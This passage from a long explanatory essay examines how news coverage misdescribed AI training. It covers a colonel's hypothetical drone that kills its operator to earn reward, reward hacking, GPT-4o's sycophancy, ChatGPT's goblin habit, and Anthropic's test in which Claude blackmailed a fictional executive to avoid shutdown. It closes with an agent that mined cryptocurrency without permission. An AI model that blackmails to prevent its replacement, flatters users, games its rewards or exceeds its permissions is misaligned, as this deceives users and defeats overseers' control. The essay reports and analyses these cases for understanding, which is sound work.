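The middle row is Hamilton's second round of training. Any deduction above 30 makes killing the operator score lower than obeying, but a deduction of 20 would leave the attack worth 80, still more than obeying. Neither deduction changes the value of destroying the tower, because no points are deducted for that.

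Rewarding the drone only for approved strikes removes its reason for both attacks, but the drone could still earn another 30 points by misleading the operator into approving strikes they would otherwise have refused.

Designers can also control a drone without points. The War Zone asked why they would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, said engineers usually add a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.

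Even with the scoring in the top row, the drone would have to discover that the attack raises its score. Someone would have to program the operator and the tower into the simulation as things a missile can hit. In the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, the drone would first have to hit one of them by accident, early enough in a mission to raise its score. If that happened once in 10,000 missions on average, the chance of seeing it would be about 10 per cent in 1,000 missions, and it would be almost certain in 100,000. That mission would score up to 100, compared with 70 for one in which the drone obeyed, and training would make the attack more likely in later missions.

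Hamilton said the system "started realising" that the operator was in its way. A system could learn to attack the operator by accident without realising this. A drone that planned ahead, as AlphaGo Zero does with its tree search, could find the attack without first doing it by accident, but its model of the world would have to include the fact that killing the operator ends the vetoes.

### Was it a plausible outcome?

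Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the story had done lasting harm. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), he said it confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military with AI. He thought the retraction made no difference to them because they still believed the story could have happened, though he believed it couldn't have.

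He is too confident if he means a simulation, since a programmer could write one that met every condition above. His case is better for a weapon in service, because the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons before fielding them, and he expected that review to catch a fault like this.

Others interviewed by DefenseScoop found the thought experiment useful. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios. Paul Scharre, who has written books on military AI, called it "a good thought experiment because sometimes systems do surprising things", but said the surprises rarely involve a system understanding its situation and turning on its controller. More often, the system takes its directions literally or finds a loophole in its reward. He gave the example of a Tetris program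 that learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

In a more recent example, from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 began to exploit its reward models during training. It wrote answers that scored better than they deserved, without interfering with the reward models themselves.

These examples support Hamilton's general point that if a badly chosen reward allows points for unwanted behaviour, training may well produce that behaviour. They don't show that a drone would get its 30 points by killing someone. In a real simulation, it might never have tried the attack, or it might have found a less dramatic trick, such as firing before the veto arrived. A thought experiment can't settle this because its author chooses what the drone does, but Hamilton presented his choice as evidence from a simulation.

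The warning would have lost little if he had called the scenario imaginary from the start. Vice compared it to the "paperclip maximizer", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. In that thought experiment, a very powerful AI told only to make as many paperclips as possible ends up removing anyone who gets in its way. People have argued about the example for years without needing to believe that anyone built the machine.

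Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, went further than Probasco and Scharre. He told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was an example of the Defense Department taking safety seriously and "should increase confidence" in its work. That is hard to reconcile with Hamilton's statement that the idea came from outside the military. Full Fact could not establish where it came from. A colonel repeating someone else's scenario is weak evidence of how carefully the Pentagon tests its systems.

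### Corrections and later versions

Most of the larger outlets added the denial within a day but still misdescribed the training. In Hamilton's account, the drone attacks because it earns points for attacking. The Guardian wrote that it "was advised" to destroy air defences, and Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) says the drone's algorithms "were told" that destroying them was the preferred option. Both phrases turn a score into an instruction, which makes the drone seem to have weighed two orders and picked one.

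About an hour after publishing its first version, The Guardian added Stefanek's denial, changed "simulated test" to "virtual test" in the opening sentence, and changed "killed its operator" to "decided to 'kill' its operator". The new wording was more careful about the death, but it credited the drone with a decision, and the headline still described a simulated test. The Guardian reported the retraction in a separate article on 3 June. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict* (2023) reproduces part of that article, but its title wrongly refers to generative AI, which produces things like text and images. Hamilton's drone supposedly learned to attack missile sites by earning points.

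Fox News first ran a headline about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. It then changed the headline to *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*, but the text beneath still referred to "one simulation test". The software developer Willison (2023), who had quoted the Society's report on his blog, added a note beneath the quotation saying that the test was a thought experiment.

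Some versions were much further from what Hamilton had said. Conservative Daily News' *US Air Force Trained A Drone With AI To Kill Targets* (2023) states the training as fact in its headline. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* changes the meaning of "training" from adjusting a machine to rehearsing for combat, and makes the imaginary operator sound like a real casualty. Full Fact quoted a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that retold the whole sequence in five short sentences without mentioning a simulation, although an attached screenshot did.

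Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, examined a video circulating on Instagram in which the YouTube commentator Philip DeFranco said the AI attacked its operators because it "knew that it got points" for destroying threats. Tuquero rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Scharre thought that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few people who follow military AI. It appeared in the same week as a public letter from AI industry leaders warning of a "risk of extinction", and Probasco suspected that this kind of anxiety had amplified the story.

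Shanahan wanted the Air Force to let Hamilton explain himself to a room of reporters. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview, the service replied only that it had quickly clarified his statement. In a later article on military AI for The War Horse, a news site about the armed forces, Stratton and Kehrt write that Hamilton talked about "the possibility" that a drone could decide to kill its operator. They keep the word "decide" but don't present the attack as something that happened.

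## Chatbots described as only predicting the next word

Many descriptions of chatbots leave out rewards used in training, the opposite of the error in Hamilton's story, which involved a drone reward that did not exist. They say that a chatbot predicts the next word, which describes only the start of its training. This omission makes the chatbot sound simpler than it is and hides choices its developer made. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards it used for ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people. A year later, the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to another reward.

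### What the phrase covers

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking (reproduced on the blog jsr6720). Rijo (2026) defined a large language model as "a neural network trained on vast text to predict the next token" in *Explaining LLM*, an October article for the trade site PPC Land. Scripps News said in a story about Apple adding ChatGPT to its devices that such models "essentially just predict the next word". The Montana television station KTVQ ran the same story as *This is how chatbots like ChatGPT work*, and compared the models to a phone's text suggestions.

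Researchers talk this way too. Sofia Serrano, lead author of a guide to language models for the public, told UW News (2024) that a language model is "essentially a next-word predictor". In The Bullshit Machines, an online course about chatbots, students consider how "fancy autocomplete machines" can do so many things so well.

The description is accurate for pretraining, where predicting the next token is the whole objective. It also fits how a finished chatbot writes. The model gives every possible next token a probability, a program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A reader who knows this will be less surprised when a chatbot writes a fluent summary of a book that doesn't exist.

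Describing chatbots as only predicting the next word leaves out the training that scores whole answers. Developers reward chatbots for answers that people prefer, for passing automatic checks and for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, from September 2025, describes a programming model trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. OpenAI wanted the model to write code in a style that human programmers like, to follow instructions closely, and to keep running tests "until passing results are achieved". Code can pass a test whether or not it resembles anything in the pretraining text.

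A short explanation can avoid the error. An explainer on the power of next-word prediction from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, says that this kind of learning is called pretraining and that the full story is more complex.

### Is a rewarded model still a predictor?

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* objects that Harper's account of language models "doesn't describe how they work". Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters but doesn't give it a new kind of output. The model still takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token. Supervised post-training even uses the same loss as pretraining. On this view, later training changes which words the model predicts, but "next-word predictor" still correctly describes the program.

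The word "predict" is misleading because it describes pretraining, in which a real next token exists and a prediction can be right or wrong. When DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on mathematics problems, its reasoning had no existing text to match, and its reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Training raised a token's probability because the token appeared in answers that scored well, whether or not a person would have written it. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero predicted people's moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played better.

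Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the disagreement more exact, because β in its formula limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. If developers measure that drift in the usual way, with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best possible model gives each answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer, r is the answer's reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model would give a plain answer 90 per cent of the time and a playful one 10 per cent. The playful answer earns a reward of 1 and the plain one earns 0. With β at 0.5, the playful answer's probability rises to 45 per cent. With β at 0.2, so that the developers penalise change less, it rises to 94 per cent.

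Harper's defenders can point to p₀ in this formula, because the trained model still depends on what the starting model learned by imitation, and an answer that had no chance before training has no chance afterwards. Their critics can point to r, which someone chose and which can turn a rare answer into the usual one. Real training only approximates the formula, but p₀ and r both affect the result there too.

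Chatbots do output next-word probabilities, but it is false to say that their developers trained them only to predict the next word. Every version of every chatbot outputs these probabilities, so this fact can't explain why one version behaves differently from another.

Harper kept the explanation simple because he was worried about people who treat chatbots as companions. He wrote that they fail to see that the models "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". The training objective doesn't settle whether a model thinks. But someone forming an attachment to a chatbot has a practical reason to know about the later training, because a company can use it to reward the chatbot for pleasing its users.

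### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had done something like that six weeks before Harper's article appeared. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instruction it receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Unlike the prompt change, the rollback replaced the model's parameters.

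OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post mentioned that OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but it didn't say what had changed in the update. Willison (2025) criticised the post as "relatively thin" and was delighted by the longer one that followed on 2 May.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses several rewards at once during reinforcement learning. These reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the rewards shape the model's behaviour.

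The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the main reward is still higher for the frank answer and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

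The user ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination may have caused the problem. The company did not report an experiment that removed only the new reward.

OpenAI's release checks had no test for sycophancy, and they missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. Such user trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among their measures. If the new reward had taught the model to collect approving ratings, a trial that counted them would tend to make the model look better.

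Futurism quoted the passage about the added reward on the day OpenAI published it, giving readers an explanation that the next-word description could not provide. On jsr6720, the blogger follows Harper's sentence with a looser version of this explanation, writing that "the machine is trained to reinforce your sentiment". This is closer to what went wrong with GPT-4o than Harper's sentence is, but it makes a side effect sound like OpenAI's aim.

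### A reward for being nerdy

The goblins were a much less serious problem, but OpenAI investigated them more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include both words in a check of its verbal habits. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed until March 2026, when there was a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

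At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and mentions of goblins were concentrated in one called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that if the models were simply reflecting an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

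The Nerdy prompt was partly responsible, since it included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures, so the company also looked at the training. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

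That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI didn't report that difference or the number of datasets, though there must have been at least 21, since no smaller number gives 76.2 per cent.

DeepSeek's method, which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, would magnify even a tiny advantage. If four of 16 attempts mention a goblin and score 0.81, and the other twelve score 0.80, each goblin attempt gets the same weight as a correct answer does when only four of the 16 are right. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains its models this way.

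The company also hasn't explained why the reward favoured creatures, or whether people, another model or a fixed rule produced the scores.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers that the model wrote under the Nerdy prompt. But the company found that during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, though from a lower starting point without it.

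This can happen because ChatGPT's personalities are different prompts for the same model. Every style uses the same parameters, so an adjustment that makes "little goblin" more likely in one style can make it more likely in the others.

Later training can then strengthen the habit, in a loop that OpenAI describes in five steps:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive phrase, such as a comparison with a goblin.
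3. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more likely, so it turns up in more of the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised learning.
5. The model learns to imitate those examples, and the phrase becomes more likely still.

The last step is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text now includes the model's own answers. Someone who knew only that the model predicts words could explain why the model copied the goblins in those examples, but not how the goblins got into them.

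GPT-5.5 provides good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality before releasing GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised training examples and found many that contained the two words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

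These findings are consistent with the loop, but they don't show how much of the spread came from reusing the model's answers and how much came directly from the shared parameters. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to train a model with the reward but without the reused answers.

Goblin mentions also spread less evenly across personalities in actual use than during training. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent in the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent in Quirky, 265 per cent in Friendly and 64 per cent in the default one, and fell in Efficient and Professional. OpenAI does not explain why this differs from the nearly equal growth it saw during training. One possible reason is that a prompt asking for a professional tone keeps goblins out of the answers even when the parameters have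 made them more likely.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI used the prompt in Codex to instruct that model never to mention goblins or the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

### Before and after OpenAI named the reward

WIRED reported the instruction on 28 April 2026, one day before OpenAI explained it, so reporters could read the prompt but knew nothing about the training. In *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, Gizmodo wrote, "It's not clear why this matters so much". It considered whether the creatures were code words for detecting attempts to tamper with the prompt, but sensibly thought this unlikely because code words would be more random. It also noticed that GPT-5.5 seemed to use "goblin" the way people use "thingy", which describes the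 habit well but doesn't explain it.

Several users guessed that the model was using the word "goblin" to describe itself, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. Others suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, inferred more from the same evidence. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), he reasoned that companies keep system prompts as short as they can, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. He was right, but his only explanation was that "AIs are weird." The reward was in OpenAI's training records, which nobody outside the company could have checked.

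After OpenAI published its findings, most coverage named the reward. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* explained that one reward signal had favoured creature words and that later training could spread them. It wrongly dated OpenAI's post to Monday instead of Wednesday. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* covered the reward, the 2.5 and 66.7 per cent figures and the feedback loop in a few short paragraphs.

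Some articles still confused the prompt with the training. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* called the instruction "hard-coded", but it was a line of text in a prompt, and OpenAI had supplied a command for removing it. PC Gamer's other article correctly distinguished the prompt from the reward, but called the instruction a "band aid" and suggested that OpenAI had not dealt with the root cause. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction did not change its parameters, but OpenAI had already removed the reward and filtered the data for later models.

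Other articles said where the reward came from, though OpenAI had not. Mother Jones (2026) wrote that human evaluators ranked the playful answers higher. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said the cause was probably a stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. People's ratings may well have played some part, for example in training a reward model, but OpenAI mentions only a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The evidence better fits Riedl's more general explanation that a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means while the model optimises for it very narrowly.

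In *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins*, Landymore quoted OpenAI's statement that it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures, but then attributed such fixations to pretraining alone, writing that they "arise unpredictably from the epic corpus of data they're trained on". The corpus explains why the model knew the word "goblin" and its use in jokes, but not why two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from a personality that wrote one response in forty.

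## Claude's blackmail test and the science-fiction explanation

Pretraining text may explain why Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a 2025 test, though it did not explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. In the test, set in an invented office, Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, so the model had fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They thought it had most likely learned this from science fiction. Several reports mentioned the science fiction but left out the gap in safety training.

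### An invented office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gives the fullest account of the test. Claude played Alex, an AI agent that controlled email at the company Summit Bridge, and its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that had opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

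The researchers wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the shutdown. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. A prompt that mentions both an affair and a shutdown may lead a model to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

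When the team removed the assigned goal from the prompt but kept the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell only to 86 per cent, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80 per cent to zero. When they removed both, none of the 16 models they tested blackmailed anyone. Adding three safety rules to the prompt, including one against using people's personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude's rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

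The goal, the threat and the affair were all in the prompt, and the test did not change Claude's parameters. Claude could not earn points in the test, unlike Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which attacked its operator to earn more of them. Anthropic has not reported any reward for blackmail, either in the test or in training. When it published the study, it knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

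### The headlines of 2025

Anthropic first made the test public in May 2025, in the system card released with Claude Opus 4. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, doesn't mention the test and reads like a rule about how the system treats anyone who tries to remove it. The article itself explained that the company was fictional and that the model resorted to blackmail when its only other choice was to accept being replaced.

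Fortune's headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), was more misleading because it seemed to describe a threat against a real engineer. In the article, though, Nolan called the test "fictional and highly contrived". Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was fairer, since a test can show that a model is able to do something.

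In *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, published in Entrepreneur magazine, Shibu (2025) reported that Claude had chosen blackmail 84 per cent of the time, a figure from the first published version of the test. That figure can't support the headline, because few readers will ever present Claude with a threat, a secret it could use for blackmail and no other way out. Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the system card that such extreme actions do not seem to reflect "a tendency that is present in ordinary contexts".

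A year later, the German technology site Heise used the headline "Why Claude blackmailed software developers", although the target was one fictional executive. Bölling's article under that headline, *Anthropic finds answer*, made clear that the company was invented. Anthropic's own wording could be just as loose. *Teaching Claude why*, its post for the general public, said that "the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down", though it had just called the dilemmas fictional. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, so the vividness was partly deliberate.

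Anthropic's researchers asked what had rewarded the blackmail, and they looked for the answer in Claude's training before the test. A reader who mistakes the scenario for part of Claude's training will naturally ask the same question but look for the answer in the scenario itself.

### Three possible causes

In a technical post of 8 May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

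1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Claude had drawn a bad lesson from some other part of its training, such as the part that builds its abilities.
3. The safety training had gaps, so Claude had not learned how to act in situations like the test and fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is "largely responsible". When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of this safety training used RLHF on ordinary conversations in which Claude had no tools. In the test, Claude could read and send email without anyone's approval. A model that has learned to refuse when a user asks for a threatening letter hasn't necessarily learned not to send one itself.

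Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar situation like this, Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in that story to behave. They write that Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

One experiment tested whether Claude was reverting to a different character. The team put Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, into another invented scenario, in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model still misbehaved often when it was called Claude, but much less than when it had a randomly chosen name. This suggests that the safety training had shaped the model's behavior as Claude more than its behavior as other characters. IFLScience reported the result as a slightly higher chance of blackmail, but the published comparison measured sabotage, and the difference was large.

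### What reduced the bad behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published *Agentic Misalignment*, so their pretraining data could not have included anything about that study.

| What the team added to training | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
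| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about good AIs | Blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

For the first row, the team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the test, each with a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused to act unethically, and used supervised learning to train it on them. This helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests.

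For the second row, the team added instructions telling the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and to work openly within society's rules. Its answers then discussed ethics more. The team deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned to give ethical reasons without being asked. With nearly three times as much of this data, misbehaviour fell to about 1 per cent.

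A much smaller set of conversations worked as well as that larger one. In these, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave advice. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs instead of about 1 per cent.

The figures of 22, 15 and 3 per cent are averages across three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Some reports mistakenly called them blackmail rates. A model that blackmailed in 60 per cent of runs and misbehaved in 3 per cent of runs on each of the other two tests would also average 22 per cent. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) correctly described the fall from 22 to 15 per cent as a change in the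 model's "propensity for misalignment".

The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent when the team trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, then on a general set of conversations. The 65 per cent is the rate for an experimental model trained without those documents and stories, so it can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent.

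Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) wrongly describes them as stories about AI characters who face the same kind of trap as Claude and choose differently. That description better fits the examples in the table's first two rows.

### When the test did become training

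According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. Bölling reported this as a sign that the problem was solved, and credited the constitution documents and stories. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test.

A good test score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model has trained on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

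The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are therefore better evidence that the newer training works. But the training data of models pretrained after Anthropic published the study may include accounts of it, just as Dhruv Batra suspected that the Moltbook agents' training data included accounts of his Facebook experiment. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a score of zero on these tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere.

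### How the gap disappeared

Anthropic published three different versions of its explanation. The technical post included both the gap in safety training and the science fiction. The public post on its website explained the gap and traced the behaviour to the pretrained model, but did not name science fiction as the cause. It also combined the first two hypotheses into one about misaligned rewards.

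Anthropic's shortest explanation, posted on X, drew much of the attention. The company said it believed the behaviour had started with "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and as wanting to preserve itself. It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This hints at the gap in training, but the company didn't mention in the post that nearly all the safety training was chat.

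Journalists who relied on the X post could easily miss the gap, and some did. Leistner (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* that Anthropic thought fictional stories were the reason. She quoted the sentence about internet text, which is broader than fiction, and described the new training but didn't explain what the old training had lacked.

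The Next Web went further, naming Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anthropic had not traced the behaviour to any particular text. The article did warn that 96 per cent was not a real-world rate and that the explanation might be incomplete.

Other reporters explained the gap. Ars Technica blamed science fiction in its headline, but its article explained that chat-based safety training had not covered the situations an agent might meet. Palat's article for Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, was one of the best accounts. She quoted the X post at length, including the sentence about post-training, and explained that the older method had worked for chatbots but not for models that use tools. The phrase "linked to" in her headline was also more cautious than "responsible".

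"Learned from science fiction" leaves out the part of the explanation about Anthropic's own decisions. The company chose what to put in Claude's safety training, while novelists had no say in whether their books became training data. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay critical of the company, makes this point forcefully, using "hyperstition" for the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps bring it about. The essay concedes that Anthropic never explicitly blamed writers, but criticizes the company for not correcting the many people who took it that way. It also argues that if stories did make a model dangerous, the company that trained on them would still be responsible, which seems right.

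### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The training gap is the best-supported part of the explanation, because Anthropic knows what it trained Claude on. There is also some evidence that the gap mattered. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations used in safety training, the model's test scores improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in the post's introduction and "small but significant" in the results. This doesn't show that the gap accounts for most of the blackmail.

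The evidence against a bad reward as the cause of the blackmail is weaker than it looks. The team ran reinforcement learning on a small model using tasks meant to teach harmlessness, and its behaviour improved. This counts against the first hypothesis, that safety training had encouraged blackmail. But the second hypothesis concerned the rest of Claude's training, and these runs left out the reinforcement learning that teaches skills such as programming. The model had seen supervised examples of mathematics and coding, but the runs didn't test whether rewarding it for completing such tasks could teach it to pursue a goal by any available means.

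The experiment with documents and stories shows that the text a model learns from can change how often it blackmails, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. It doesn't show which text had caused the blackmail, because the team added good stories without removing bad ones. The critical essay offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have imitated stories about people, such as an employee who is about to lose his job and knows his boss's secret, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, enough stories about admirable AIs might have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail.

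One reader commented on the essay that the results still make pretraining a plausible source, since changes to the pretraining text affected the model's behaviour even after further training. That is a fair defence of the claim about pretraining, but it gives little support to the narrower claim about evil AIs.

Anthropic's 2025 results also suggest that science fiction is an incomplete explanation. All 16 models were presumably trained on plenty of it, yet their blackmail rates in the main version of the test ranged from zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic had tuned the prompts on Claude models, which may explain part of the difference, but the rate for Claude Haiku 3.5 was only 10 per cent.

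Another result fits poorly with the idea that Claude was continuing a story. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. One might expect the reverse if Claude had been knowingly writing fiction. But characters in a story also treat its events as real, and Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

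A direct test of the science-fiction claim would require pretraining similar models with and without stories about evil AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to this than Anthropic did. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown.

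The version trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent, adding documents about misaligned AIs raised it to 51, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rates were 40 per cent with ordinary text, 22 with filtering, 40 with the documents about misaligned AIs and 6 with those about well-behaved AIs.

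The filtering result supports Anthropic's broader claim that text about AI affects how a model behaves. It doesn't show that fiction in particular has this effect, because the filter also removed news and technical writing. The evidence that documents about misaligned AIs do harm is weaker. Random choices would score 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 is hard to interpret, and there was no rise on the separate questions. After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents did have a lasting bad effect.

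## The crypto-mining agent and the motive the press supplied

In March 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent called ROME had mined cryptocurrency without permission while its developers were training it. This happened on real servers, whereas Claude's blackmail of an executive took place in a fictional office. ROME's developers, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, described what the agent did but said very little about the cause. Several outlets explained the behavior by writing that mining had helped the agent earn more reward, which the developers had not reported.

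### What the developers reported

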